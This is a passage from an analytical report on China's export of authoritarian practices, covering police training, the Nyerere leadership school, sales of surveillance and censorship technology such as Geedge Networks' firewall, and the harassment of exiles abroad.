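Formal agreements usually accompany the training. Zhuang, Greitens and Waltz (2026), in *China's Police and Security Cooperation Agreements*, found that China's Ministry of Public Security had signed at least 205 agreements since 2006, with at least 74 countries and Taiwan. Chinese sources claimed more than 400 in 2023, so the count is probably incomplete. Countries with agreements also tend to receive training and frequent visits from Chinese security officials. Greitens, Kardon and Waltz (2025), in *A New World Cop on the Beat?*, counted at least 40 meetings between the minister of public security and senior foreign counterparts in 2023. The Chinese military held about 25 senior-level visits that year.

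Signing an agreement with the ministry is weak evidence of a country's politics. Vietnam, Cambodia, Myanmar and Russia have signed the most, followed by the United States, whose attorney general signed five memorandums with the ministry in 2006 on subjects including terrorism, drugs and cybercrime. Across the 170 agreements with single countries, the most common subjects were transnational crime (69) and drugs (61). Another 52 mentioned building up police forces through training, equipment or technical support, which in Europe often meant only joint patrols with Chinese officers. Zhuang and colleagues found no clear change in the subjects over 20 years, although Xi claimed a much larger role for China in world security during that time.

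The more political agreements target the "three evils", the Party's term for terrorism, separatism and extremism. The phrase puts a peaceful campaigner for Uyghur independence in the same category as a bomber. Of the 24 agreements that China signed through the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security group that includes Russia and most of Central Asia, 17 dealt with terrorism or the three evils. Governments that adopt the phrase are deferring to Beijing on a core interest, but they can keep their own political systems, as Mongolia has.

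### The 795 training programmes in the Commerce Ministry's files

Yau's study covers civilian officials as well as police. It draws on 1,691 Commerce Ministry files describing 795 programmes in 2021 and 2022, when teaching had apparently moved online because of the pandemic. According to Yau, 21,123 people took part. Yau reports obtaining the files but does not explain how. AFP described them as publicly available in a report carried in VOA's *China promoting authoritarian governance in developing world*. The Atlantic Council published 14 of the programme descriptions, with personal details removed.

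The files give each programme's title, aims, lecturers and outline, and the kind of official it was meant for. Yau read them and sorted the programmes into six groups. Yau labelled about 25% "clearly authoritarian" because they taught practices that liberal democracies widely regard as direct infringements of personal freedom, such as state control of the media. Yau labelled another 10% "potentially authoritarian", including programmes on technologies that a government could use for surveillance but might not. The remaining programmes covered subjects such as mining, satellite imagery, soybean farming and preschool education.

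Some files show a clear political purpose. A seminar in June 2021 for presidential advisers and cabinet-level officials aimed to expand "the international influence" of China's system of governance. It introduced Xi's ideas about governing, China's political system and how its leaders make decisions. Another course taught African city planners to use information technology to manage public safety.

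Yau also found political content in courses on technical subjects. Programmes on beekeeping and bamboo forestry began with the Party's latest reform principles. In a port management seminar for officials from central and eastern Europe, two or three of the 15 topics concerned China's reforms, its fight against poverty or its handling of covid. Yau concluded that Beijing was telling officials throughout the developing world that authoritarian rule had produced China's economic success.

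That goes further than the files can prove. Yau had no lecture texts, and partly inferred the message from what lecturers had said elsewhere. One of the six lecturers on port management, Ding Yifan, had argued in an online lecture in 2017 that multiparty politics would tear China apart. He may have repeated this to the port officials, or spoken only about shipping. His argument was also about China, and did not imply that Poland should abolish its opposition parties. Most governments praise their own record to visitors. The seminar for presidential advisers is therefore better evidence than the beekeeping course of an effort to spread Chinese political practice.

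Most programmes also required trainees to write a report beforehand on their country's work in the field, its foreign partners and possible cooperation with China. Yau thinks these reports help Beijing gather intelligence and identify officials who might be useful later. That would benefit China even if the lectures didn't change the trainees' views.

Asked about the study, China's foreign ministry told AFP that China had never imposed its "own path or system" on other countries and never would. Yau had accused Beijing of promoting its system rather than imposing it, so the denial and the study's main finding can both be true.

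### The Nyerere school in Tanzania

The Party trains foreign politicians through its International Department, which manages relations with other parties. According to the Atlantic Council study, the department at first taught governance only to ruling parties organised like China's, such as Vietnam's. It now teaches parties from democracies too.

The Mwalimu Julius Nyerere Leadership School opened near Dar es Salaam in early 2022. China provided $40 million for its buildings. The school belongs to the ruling parties of Tanzania, South Africa, Mozambique, Angola, Namibia and Zimbabwe, which have held power since independence or, in South Africa, since the end of apartheid. In 1985 Deng told Nyerere, Tanzania's first president, that China's reforms, if they succeeded, could "provide some experience for developing countries". Xi has taken a personal interest in the school. When trainees wrote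 to him in 2022, he answered in less than a week, according to FPRI's *Political Training Under the Belt and Road Initiative* (2022).

Amélie Wurl, a researcher in Berlin, visited the school in 2023 and interviewed administrators and participants. She found that the African parties had approached Beijing with the idea (Wurl 2026, *China in the Classroom of an African Cadre School*). They run the school, choose who attends, pay about $700 per workshop participant and do most of the work on the curriculum. Their motive is largely domestic. Younger voters care less about the liberation struggle than their parents did, and the parties want to revive its appeal before they lose power.

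China still has considerable influence on the teaching. Officials from the International Department regularly contribute to courses, and Beijing's Renmin University helps provide master's and doctoral degrees. Chinese authors linked to the Party wrote 21 of the 102 articles in the first eight issues of the school's magazine. Some Chinese articles present Chinese ideas of political order as better suited to Africa than Western multiparty democracy. In May 2026 the school opened a research centre for Xi Jinping Thought, the Party's official version of Xi's ideas.

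Pulitzer Center's *In Tanzania, Beijing Is Running a Training School for Authoritarianism* (2023), an investigation by Axios and the Danish newspaper Politiken, found that teachers from China told African politicians that a ruling party should stand above the government and the courts. Collin Ngujapeua, a local official in Namibia's ruling party, said an instructor had advised trainees to solve their problems inside the party "instead of going to court". Ngujapeua wanted Namibia to bring party and government closer together in this way. In a report to his party, he promised to "take out tigers", a phrase from Xi's anti-corruption campaign. Lufunyo Hussein, a Tanzanian public servant who teaches at the school, also liked the idea but said that Tanzania chose from many foreign models.

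This comes closer to exporting the Party's system than anything in the police courses, because control over the state and the courts is central to one-party rule. Opposition parties are not allowed to attend. The International Republican Institute, which the American government funds, also trains politicians in Tanzania, but its lessons include how to accept defeat in an election.

Beijing has still not required the six parties to apply the lessons. The Chinese embassy in Washington told Axios, "We don't seek to export our system." Xu Sujiang, the Party's representative at the school, described its purpose partly in electoral terms. He said renewal would help the parties contest increasingly competitive multiparty elections, according to *CPC, FRELIMO sees MJNLS as key player in rebirth of liberation movements*, a report in Tanzania's Daily News. Beijing appears to want these old friends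 to stay in office, and to be willing to work with elections as long as they do.

### Does training change how countries are governed?

Most of the available figures measure only participation. allAfrica reported that the Nyerere school held 93 programmes with more than 14,700 participants between February 2022 and December 2025. These figures don't show what the participants did afterwards. Greitens and colleagues call the effects of police training "largely unknown", and Yau did not try to measure the effects of the Commerce Ministry's courses. Wurl thinks it is too early to trace the Nyerere school's influence on policy.

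Interviews suggest that many trainees are hard to convert. Ena Dion and Matt Herbert, the two researchers in the USIP interview, drew on conversations with police officials in Africa, Latin America and Asia. Many had accepted Chinese help simply to fill gaps in skills or equipment. Officials often complained that the training was not useful, and some officers said that it served Chinese interests more than their own needs and that Chinese police did little to follow it up. They may have been more critical because they were talking to an American institute. Politicians may respond differently from police, as Ngujapeua's enthusiasm suggests, but the view of one local official doesn't show what all six parties think.

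In a crude comparison, the countries behind the Nyerere school have not all become more repressive. In May 2024 South Africa's ruling party lost its parliamentary majority for the first time, accepted the result and formed a coalition that included its largest rival. Namibia's opposition challenged that year's presidential election in the Supreme Court, which heard the case and dismissed it. But Tanzania became much more repressive. Before its election in October 2025, the authorities charged the main opposition leader with treason and barred his party from running. The president won almost 98% of the vote, and security forces reportedly killed hundreds of people in the unrest that followed.

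All three ruling parties own the same school, so the school cannot explain why their countries diverged. Tanzania was legally a one-party state from 1965 to 1992, and its government had banned opposition rallies for years before the school opened. Chinese lessons may have encouraged politicians who already wanted more control. In South Africa, independent courts and election officials would have made it much harder to act on the same lessons.

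To measure the effect of training, researchers would need to compare trainees with similar officials who did not attend, both before and after the course. Comparing only countries would mislead, because a government already planning a crackdown may be more eager to send its police to China.

Research on American training suggests that the effects could be large and unintended. Jesse Dillon Savage and Jonathan Caverley (2017), in *When Human Capital Threatens the Capitol*, found that countries whose soldiers received American military training were more likely to experience coup attempts. They argue that training gives officers skills and standing that a ruler cannot easily take back. Chinese training could likewise make a presidential guard more dangerous to the president.

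Training could also make governments more deferential to China by making them depend on it. Greitens and colleagues warn that some countries may come to need China's help to keep control of their own territory. A president whose police relied on Chinese instructors, software and spare parts would find it risky to refuse a request from Beijing to return a dissident, even if the training had not otherwise changed how the country was governed.

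## Selling surveillance and censorship systems

Chinese companies sell much of the equipment that could make a foreign police force dependent on China. An Associated Press investigation found that they supply at least 150 countries with surveillance technology, from street cameras to systems that filter a whole country's internet traffic. A ruler can use this equipment against opponents without admiring the Communist Party or copying its institutions. The trade could therefore spread some of the Party's practices even if the sellers only want to make money.

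### Safe cities and the Carnegie index

Huawei's "safe city" networks, like the one in Uganda, are the best known of these products. Software in the police control room can search the cameras' video for a face or a number plate. Huawei began marketing the systems abroad in 2010 and by 2019 had installed them in 700 cities across more than 100 countries, according to Carter and Carter's *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*. ZTE, a smaller Chinese rival, had built similar systems in 160 cities. China's Export-Import Bank has made subsidised loans to Huawei's customers.

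Some governments that buy surveillance systems want people to know they are being watched. In February 2017, during a conflict in Cameroon's English-speaking regions, the front page of the state newspaper announced a Huawei contract for 1,500 cameras and nine command centres. But many democracies buy such systems too. In *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, the American political scientist Steven Feldstein found Chinese suppliers of AI surveillance in 63 countries and American ones in 32. About half of the advanced democracies in his index used the technology, a larger share than among autocracies. A purchase is therefore weak evidence that a government is becoming more repressive.

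### How economists counted 1,636 deals

Feldstein had few staff and meant his index as a snapshot. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, used it to build a record of trade in facial recognition and related technology. The April 2025 version started with the 1,300 sources in Feldstein's bibliography. Software extracted the seller, buyer and year from each source, and research assistants checked the results. Only 313 of the sources described a deal.

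They then searched the websites and press coverage of every company in the index. To avoid depending on Feldstein's choice of companies, they did the same for 2,878 surveillance-AI firms listed in Capital IQ, a financial database. In total they found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, with sellers in 36 countries and buyers in 136. China had the most export deals, with 250, and the United States came second with 215. China's lead was proportionally larger in "smart city" systems, where it had 158 deals and Germany, the runner-up, had 124.

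These totals include purchases as different as a Huawei safe city in Laos and the security equipment that the German company Bosch supplied for the bridge between Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macau. They also include sales between private companies, because many of these are subcontracts for a government. The data cover only deals that were made public, so secret sales are missing, and the researchers could see the price of only about 5% of the deals. American companies might be reluctant to announce sales to dictators, but the researchers got very similar results when they compared China with the rest of the world excluding the United States.

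China exports a great deal of almost everything, so its 250 deals do not by themselves show that it specialises in surveillance. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared them with China's trade in other advanced technologies. They took UN trade records for 16 product categories linked to fields such as robotics, drones and genomics. For each pair of countries, they checked whether one had sold the other anything in each category, and allowed for the size of the two economies and the distance between them. They then calculated a difference between two gaps:

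(China's likelihood of selling surveillance AI − other exporters' likelihood) − (China's likelihood of selling other frontier technologies − other exporters' likelihood)

The difference was about 47 percentage points. Nearly all of it came from surveillance AI, because China was about as likely to sell the other technologies to a given country as any exporter of its size. The United States also had an advantage in surveillance AI, but it was more than ten points smaller. The exact figure is somewhat uncertain because it comes from comparing announced deals with customs records, and because some of the 16 categories, such as the one covering steam turbines, are only loosely connected to frontier technology.

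### Which governments buy from China

Beraja and colleagues divided the buyers using Polity, a standard scale of how democratic governments are. They called countries with high scores mature democracies and put the rest together as autocracies and weak democracies. Among the world's 100 largest economies, the average number of deals per country was:

| Seller | Mature democracies | Autocracies and weak democracies |
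|---|---|---|
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |

Mature democracies bought more than twice as much overall as autocracies and weak democracies, largely because they are richer, but they bought less from China. Autocracies and weak democracies still made only about a quarter of their deals with China, and they had plenty of other suppliers.

Relative to its other frontier exports, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. None of its other frontier exports showed this pattern, and American surveillance AI showed no significant difference in either direction. Countries that received Chinese aid were no more likely than others to buy surveillance AI from China. The limits that Microsoft, IBM and Google have put on some of their sales don't explain the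 pattern either, because China's exports already went disproportionately to less democratic buyers before the first of those limits in 2018.

Chinese companies may simply be good at making what these governments want. In earlier research, the same economists found that contracts with Chinese police forces gave AI companies money and data, such as video from street cameras, and that companies that won these contracts became more likely to export. The Party's effort to control China's population helped create an export industry, whether or not anyone in Beijing intended to sell to foreign governments.

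### Purchases in years of unrest

Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest. Beraja and colleagues measured unrest with GDELT, a database of political events drawn from news reports worldwide. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, the chance of a purchase that year went up by 7 to 10 percentage points. They found no such rise in the years before or after the unrest, in purchases of American surveillance AI or other Chinese frontier technology, or among mature democracies.

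This suggests that worried rulers drive the purchases. Imports of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern, but Chinese investment in infrastructure did not, so the sales probably did not result only from China paying more attention to a country in trouble. However, annual figures cannot show whether a contract came before or after protests in the same year. GDELT's unrest events also include threats, demands and expressions of disapproval, which can occur without street protests.

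Countries that bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest saw the quality of their elections fall further between 2005 and about 2020. The measure covered harassment of the opposition, media bias, violence and election monitoring. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that the purchases caused the decline. A ruler determined to stay in office may buy cameras, arrest opponents and keep out election monitors at about the same time, without the cameras causing the rest. Buying American surveillance AI during unrest was associated with a similar decline, though the estimate was less precise. That counts against the idea that Chinese technology is uniquely damaging.

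They also found that only one of the 21 countries that had bought the most in years of unrest went on to become a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the other 23. These numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion, and rulers determined to prevent democracy may be the most eager buyers.

### What happened after Huawei arrived

Carter and Carter come closer to measuring an effect. They studied 153 Huawei projects, worth about $1.6 billion, in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. They compared each country with a weighted average of countries that had no Huawei project, choosing the weights to match the country's earlier record of digital repression. If the country then became more repressive than that average, they attributed the difference to the project.

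In autocracies, digital surveillance, internet shutdowns, filtering and the punishment of people for what they wrote online increased. The study found no effect in democracies, which it attributes to courts, legislatures, independent media and active civil societies. General expansion of a country's digital infrastructure did not have these effects. But the method can mislead if a government was already planning a crackdown for reasons its earlier record did not reveal. There may also have been abuse in some democracies, even though the average effect among them was zero.

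Carter and Carter disagree with Beraja and colleagues about who gets the technology, finding that Huawei's projects followed market size, demand for cheap telecoms and earlier Chinese aid, and that regime type made no difference. The disagreement is smaller than it looks because the two teams studied different goods. Every country wants a phone network, while facial recognition especially appeals to a government that fears its citizens. An earlier paper limited to Africa, also called *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, found that autocracies received 81% of Huawei's transfers to the continent. It also found signs of a small fall in human rights abuses in Africa's democracies, though that result was less consistent.

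*Can Big Brother Travel?* (2025), a University of Chicago thesis that also uses GDELT, argues that scholars have substantially overstated China's export of digital repression.

### What Geedge Networks sells

The leaked internal files of Geedge Networks, a Chinese company, show more than deal statistics do about what happens after a sale. Geedge sells governments a commercial version of the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites. Fang Binxing, an engineer known as the father of the Great Firewall, co-founded the company in 2018. Journalists, human rights groups and technical researchers spent almost a year studying more than 100,000 leaked documents before publishing their findings in September 2025. Hacktivists released the full collection, about 600 gigabytes, the same month.

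The technology at its centre is *deep packet inspection*. Data crosses the internet in small packets, each with an address and some content. Ordinary network equipment reads the address and passes the packet on. Deep packet inspection also examines the content and the pattern of the traffic, including the size and timing of packets it cannot decrypt. Encryption hides what people read and write on most websites, but the network operator can usually still see which site they visited and often which app they used. Companies also use deep packet inspection to manage busy networks and detect attacks.

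Geedge's main product, the Tiangou Secure Gateway, can do this for an entire country. Internet providers install it in their data centres, where it can record traffic and block websites or apps. It can also follow individual users and estimate a phone's location from the mast the phone is using. A companion program called Cyber Narrator lets officials search the records, for example to find people who use virtual private networks (VPNs), which help users get around censorship. According to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025), the tools can also attack websites and infect users' devices with malware, though any particular customer may not have used these features.

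The customer decides what to block. According to *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* (Tong and Cai, 2025), local staff use a management program to choose which VPNs and similar tools to allow or forbid. Geedge also makes suggestions, and gave Myanmar's military government a list of 55 apps to block first, including the messaging app Signal.

Geedge keeps control of the underlying inspection software and updates it remotely from China, so features it first tested in Xinjiang or another Chinese region can reach foreign customers. It also keeps a shared database of VPN servers and similar services that its systems have detected anywhere in the world. When one customer exposes a server, others can quickly block it.

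Technical researchers at InterSecLab found that Geedge employees in China helped run customers' systems, according to Global Voices. Geedge also shared data about internet users in its customers' countries with students at MESA Lab, a research group at the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. It is unclear how much access Geedge has in each country. *Silk Road of Surveillance* (2025), by the covert activist group Justice For Myanmar, describes a separate management network in Myanmar that is probably cut off from the public internet.

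### Geedge in Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar

Kazakhstan was Geedge's first foreign government client. The company worked with President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, who took office in 2019 promising a "state that listens" to its citizens. Geedge's tools helped the authorities monitor the discussions that followed. Kazakhstan's government already had its own interest in surveillance. In 2019 it had told people in the capital to install a certificate that would have let it read their encrypted traffic.

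Geedge started work in Ethiopia in about 2021, during the war in the northern region of Tigray. Researchers said the authorities used its system to detect and respond to unrest. The authorities had already bought surveillance tools from other suppliers. Years earlier, researchers had found spyware from the Italian company Hacking Team on the computers of Ethiopian journalists abroad.

Pakistan had a national firewall before the Chinese company Geedge supplied one. Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) traced the first version to 2018 and to equipment from Sandvine, a Canadian company. Sandvine left in 2023 as criticism of its work there grew, and Geedge quickly replaced it. Geedge reused some of Sandvine's installations, according to The Globe and Mail's *Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall’s censorship* (2025). Sandvine, now called AppLogic Networks, said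 it had not been aware of Geedge and that any equipment Geedge reused was off-the-shelf hardware.

The new firewall also has parts from the American company Niagara Networks and the French company Thales. Thales said its product only manages software licences and has nothing to do with surveillance. Pakistan taps phones with a separate system, built with technology from the German company Utimaco and the Emirati company Datafusion. Amnesty International says this system lets the government spy on more than four million people at a time.

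Geedge installed a pilot system in Myanmar in 2022, more than a year after the army seized power. By 2024 its equipment was in 26 data centres belonging to 13 telecoms companies, and it had helped the army enforce a ban on VPNs. The companies included a subsidiary of China Unicom, a Chinese state-owned company, and Frontiir, in which British, Norwegian and Danish public funds had invested. Frontiir denies having the equipment, but Justice For Myanmar and InterSecLab think the files show otherwise.

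Myanmar's generals had other ways to find their opponents. After the coup, the Norwegian telecoms company Telenor gave them customer data or blocked customers' phones in some 1,300 cases, according to documents obtained by Norway's public broadcaster. Justice For Myanmar links some of that data to the arrest of two activists whom the army later executed. Geedge's system could make such searches much faster, but Tong and Cai found no direct evidence that the authorities had yet used it to target activists.

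*Geedge Cases*, a 2026 study by Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues, tested millions of web addresses that appear in the leaked files and found about 114,000 of them blocked in Pakistan and about 3,100 in Myanmar. Among the million most popular websites, Pakistan blocked 19,406 and Myanmar 1,713. The tests show how widely each country censors the web, but they cannot show whose equipment did the blocking or which blocks were political. One of the leaked files with the most blocked addresses was a list of pornographic sites.

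Geedge made censorship more effective in all four countries, but none of them became authoritarian because of it. Kazakhstan and Ethiopia already had repressive governments, Myanmar's army had already taken power, and Pakistan's army had long limited what elected politicians could do. By the definitions used here, Geedge's work in these countries is regime support. The files also mention a fifth foreign client under the code name A24, which the researchers could not identify.

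### How much Beijing has to do with it

Tong and Cai write that Beijing is systematically equipping foreign governments to copy its internet controls, but they also say that the leak contains no explicit directive from the Chinese state. The leak also has little information about prices or contracts. Leaked company files don't always include government instructions, so the lack of a directive doesn't prove that nobody in Beijing was involved.

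There are good reasons to think the state at least approved. Geedge develops its software with MESA Lab, and Chinese plans for the Belt and Road list network security as an area for cooperation. Fang said he founded the company in response to the government's policy of encouraging firms to expand abroad, and in January 2024 he spoke of "promoting Chinese solutions to the world". But an entrepreneur in China has reason to present his business as part of national policy, whatever his motives, so Fang's statements are weaker evidence than the work with MESA Lab.

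Geedge was also a fairly small business. Its revenue grew from $11.1 million in 2018 to $18.5 million in 2021, according to Justice For Myanmar's *The Myanmar junta’s partners in digital surveillance and censorship*. The 2021 figure is less than the median price of a single Chinese deal in Beraja and colleagues' data. If spreading the Great Firewall was a priority for Beijing, it had not yet put much money into this company.

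Foreign governments clearly wanted the technology. Pakistan bought a firewall from Canada, and Myanmar's state telecoms company had worked on phone interception with the Israeli firm Cognyte before the coup. The Globe and Mail notes that Western companies have sold filtering tools to authoritarian governments for decades. It also reports that Geedge gave Kazakhstan, Ethiopia and Myanmar new capabilities, so Chinese supply still made a difference there.

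China and the West have differed more in how they responded once abuses became public. In February 2024 the United States put Sandvine on a sanctions list for helping authoritarian governments censor and monitor the web. It removed the company that October, after Sandvine had left several dozen countries and promised to focus on democracies. Beijing has not publicly put similar pressure on Geedge, and China's foreign ministry did not answer The Globe and Mail's questions. Chinese companies can therefore still sell to governments that Western companies have stopped supplying. Beijing can help autocrats this way without choosing the customers' political systems or even knowing about every sale.

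### What the customer gets

When a government buys one of these systems, its successors can use it too. Pakistan used the Sandvine firewall while Imran Khan was prime minister, from 2018 to 2022. By February 2024 he was in prison and could not stand in that month's election. Soon after the vote, the authorities blocked the social network X for more than a year, which made it harder for his supporters to organise. In Zambia, Lungu lost the 2021 election, and his successor inherited whatever surveillance equipment his government left behind.

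Surveillance technology does not guarantee that a government keeps control. Carter and Carter cite earlier work by Feldstein on governments that bought digital repression tools and had trouble using them. Iran had advanced Chinese surveillance technology when an economic crisis set off nationwide protests in late December 2025. Probe International's *Protests exposed regime's reliance on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026), a commentary by an advocacy group, argues that the technology made the crackdown worse. The Chinese systems may have helped the authorities identify people, but they did not prevent the protests. The government still used mass shootings and arrests to suppress them, and early counts put the death toll above 2,500. The commentary does not establish how many arrests depended on Chinese equipment.

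Customers also come to depend on the supplier. Geedge offered Myanmar long-term software licences and three years of free support, with monthly updates. After that, it expected the government to pay for support, including two engineers based in the country. Censorship systems need regular updates because VPN makers keep changing their products to avoid blocks. If Geedge stopped the updates, its firewall would gradually work less well. Geedge also has software that can put a time limit on a customer's access.

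No one has shown that Beijing has used this dependence to make a government obey. Pakistan replaced Sandvine within months, which suggests that such pressure would have limits. But Pakistan could do so because another country sold a similar product. If Chinese systems became much better than all the others, customers would have more to lose by offending Beijing.

Some observers think that buyers also adopt a Chinese idea of how to govern. Michael Caster of Article 19, a British free-speech organisation, told The Globe and Mail that Geedge's work was about "normative and narrative change". He pointed to the spread of "cyber sovereignty", a principle Fang helped develop, which holds that each state may control the internet within its borders. InterSecLab argues that China is laying the foundation for a "federated" system, in which governments run their own networks on Chinese technology and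 learn from one another's experience. Geedge's shared database is a real technical step towards such a system, but Pakistan's rulers had already decided to control the internet when they were still buying from Canada.

Venezuela went further, taking an idea from China as well as equipment. Carter and Carter describe how ZTE helped the Venezuelan government create a "fatherland card", an identity card linked to a database of people's medical histories, finances, party membership and voting. The government appears to have used it to steer benefits to loyal citizens and keep track of opponents. An adviser who objected to the scheme said, "What we saw in China changed everything." But the card did not give Venezuela's government a disciplined party like China's, and it kept holding elections that it manipulated.

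Nepal's cameras serve one of Beijing's core interests more directly. The Associated Press found thousands of Chinese cameras watching Tibetan refugees in Kathmandu and reported that the surveillance had stifled their once-lively campaign for a free Tibet. The cameras also gave Nepal, which is short of money, a cheap way to police the city, and the country still elects its government.

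## Silencing critics abroad

Beijing tries to silence many people who have left China, including the Tibetans under camera surveillance in Nepal. *Transnational repression* is a government's intimidation, surveillance or forced return of people living outside its borders. China can sell a firewall only to a government that wants one, but its police can threaten an exile in Paris without France's consent by visiting the exile's parents in China.

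### Sharp power and ordinary diplomacy

Political scientists used to divide a country's influence into hard power, which works by force or payment, and soft power, which works by attraction. Neither term covers threatening someone's mother or secretly sponsoring a radio station in another country. In 2017 the National Endowment for Democracy, which the US Congress funds to promote democracy abroad, coined the term *sharp power* for influence that works by censorship, manipulation or pressure. Its report *Sharp Power*, a study of Chinese and Russian activity in four young democracies in Latin America and Central Europe, called such efforts sharp because they "pierce, penetrate, or perforate" a country's politics and media. The executive summary, *From ‘Soft Power’ to ‘Sharp Power’* (2017), argued that activities that seem harmless in one country look far more disturbing when added together.

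Adding them together is also the term's weakness. The summary recommended more suspicion even of exchange programmes backed by authoritarian governments, which puts scholarships in the same category as blackmail, although democracies fund scholarships too. Joseph Nye, the American scholar who coined "soft power", proposed in 2018 judging such efforts by whether they are open. He thought other countries should accept broadcasts that China's state news agency makes under its own name, but that Beijing crossed a line when its state radio secretly backed 33 stations in 14 countries. In a working draft, the National Endowment for Democracy (2026) separates attempts to stop people speaking freely from direct interference in politics, such as funding a preferred candidate. That distinction matters here because a government that wants to silence criticism of itself may not care who wins a foreign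 election.

### Threats to relatives and surveillance of exiles

In May 2024 Jiang Shengda, a Beijing-born artist, was about to address a protest in Paris against a visit by Xi when his mother phoned from China. He guessed that the police had forced her to call, and did not answer. Plain-clothes officers had been visiting his parents for months, and that night they demanded that his father come out to meet them. Jiang gave his speech, but other members of his group have quit activism after similar pressure on their families.

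ICIJ, an international consortium of investigative journalists, told his story in *China Targets*, a 2025 investigation with 42 media partners. The reporters interviewed 105 people in 23 countries whom Chinese authorities had targeted. Half said police or state security officers had intimidated or questioned their relatives in China or Hong Kong. Sixty believed Chinese officials or people working for them had followed or spied on them, 27 described online smear campaigns, and 22 said civilian supporters of the Party had threatened or assaulted them. China's embassy in Washington called the allegations groundless.

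According to ICIJ's account of its methods, the reporters checked the testimony against secret recordings of police interrogations, officers' text messages and screenshots of hacking alerts. They also compared it with a 2013 training presentation for police in a county in Xinjiang, which lists 18 ways to control people the Party considers dangerous. These include the "emotional influence of kinship", meaning pressure through the family, and "cutting off oxygen", meaning reducing a target's income. The testimony closely matched the presentation, which suggests that the police are using methods abroad that they already use at home.

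ICIJ looked for people with a story to tell, so the 105 people are not a representative sample and can't be used to estimate what share of Chinese people overseas face such pressure. ICIJ probably missed the people Beijing silenced most completely, since they are the least likely to talk to a journalist. Some of those who believed they were being followed may also have been mistaken.

Soon after *China Targets* appeared, people posing as ICIJ reporters approached journalists, Taiwanese officials and human rights advocates to ask for sensitive information. ICIJ (2026) and Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, concluded that Beijing had sponsored a coordinated espionage campaign, and Taiwanese investigators later corroborated this. ICIJ also classified 59 of 106 Chinese non-governmental organisations at the UN in Geneva as fronts for the government. Some had watched and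 intimidated activists who came to testify. But ICIJ counted any organisation that met one of three criteria, and only 28 of the 59 met more than one. One criterion was making pro-China statements, which an independent group might also do.

### Interpol notices and forced returns

Threatening relatives does not work on every exile, and some exiles have no relatives left in China. Beijing can then try to have the person arrested through Interpol, the international police organisation. Interpol makes no arrests itself, but it circulates "red notices", in which one country asks the others to detain a suspect while it seeks extradition. Although Interpol's rules forbid political requests, its staff generally assume that a member country's accusations are valid. According to *Collaboration and Resistance*, a report for the American democracy group Freedom House (Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan, 2026),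 a task force of 45 people has to check more than 10,000 red notices a year.

ICIJ examined nearly 50 cases in which China had pursued people through red notices since Interpol set up that task force in 2016. The targets included businesspeople, Uyghurs, democracy activists and followers of the banned Falun Gong spiritual movement. Common flaws included thin evidence and arrest warrants that did not match other documents. Interpol publishes few notices, so outsiders can't tell whether these cases are typical of China's requests. A notice can do great harm even if Interpol cancels it. Morocco arrested Idris Hasan, a Uyghur computer engineer, on a Chinese red notice in July 2021. Interpol withdrew the notice within weeks, but Morocco held him until February 2025.

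China has had more success by asking governments directly. In February 2025 Thailand deported 40 Uyghur men to China after holding them for more than a decade. Other countries had offered to take them in, and the men had gone on hunger strike. Thailand's deputy foreign minister said returning them helped the country avoid "retaliation from China". In the following months Beijing promised money for Thai farming, vehicle manufacturing and data industries. More recently Malaysia detained and deported Abdulhakim Idris, a Uyghur advocate, according to New Eurasia's *‘Escalating efforts’*.

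Some governments also help China in smaller ways. ICIJ (2025) found that on at least seven of Xi's 31 international trips between 2019 and 2024, local police kept dissent away from him by infringing protesters' rights, sometimes arresting people on spurious grounds.

### What Freedom House counts

Freedom House has recorded 1,375 cases of transnational repression by at least 54 governments since 2014, including 126 in 2025. China was responsible for 319 of the 1,375, according to CIVICUS Lens, a magazine published by an alliance of civil society groups. That is 23%, the largest share of any country.

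The researchers compile the list from news reports, human rights groups, international organisations and other public sources. They include only direct, physical acts such as killings, assaults, kidnappings, detentions and deportations. The midnight summons to Jiang's father would not count, nor would hacking or an online smear. Freedom House's *Authoritarian Collaboration Fueled Transnational Repression in 2025* says the list probably captures only a small fraction of cases. A single decision can also distort a year's figures, as Thailand's did in 2025. The list is better for comparing countries and methods than for judging whether Beijing is trying harder than before.

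More incidents of physical repression have taken place in Thailand than in any other host country, and exiles are in more danger when the surrounding countries are autocracies rather than democracies. Democratic governments rarely help foreign security services catch dissidents, but their immigration officials can still put dissidents at risk. In 2025 the United States detained Guan Heng, who had fled China after secretly filming detention centres in Xinjiang. He is still in the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service's *"Transnational Repression" and U.S. Policy*, the American intelligence agencies' annual threat assessments for 2025 and 2026 do not discuss transnational repression.

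China therefore tries to silence its critics wherever they live, and its approach within its region differs mainly in method. It can have a critic deported from Bangkok, but in Dublin or Toronto it has to rely on pressure on relatives, hacking and intimidation.

### Police stations in other countries

In 2022 Safeguard Defenders, a human rights group based in Madrid, counted 102 unofficial Chinese police stations in 53 countries. It found most of them through announcements by Chinese police forces and state media. Police from a few Chinese cities and counties had set them up, often inside shops or the offices of hometown associations. Much of the work was routine, such as helping people renew Chinese driving licences, and Beijing described the stations as service centres run by volunteers. But Safeguard Defenders also found cases where staff had helped pressure suspects to return to China.

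Governments that investigated the stations reached different conclusions. Ireland and the Netherlands ordered the stations on their territory to close. British police found no evidence of illegal activity at the sites reported in Britain. In New York, Chen Jinping, who had helped open a station in Manhattan's Chinatown for the Chinese government, pleaded guilty in December 2024 to conspiring to act as its agent. The total of 102 stations shows how widely Chinese police had established a presence, but not how many stations coerced anyone. Closing the stations would not have helped Jiang, because the officers who contacted Jiang's parents were in China.

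### Hong Kong's bounties

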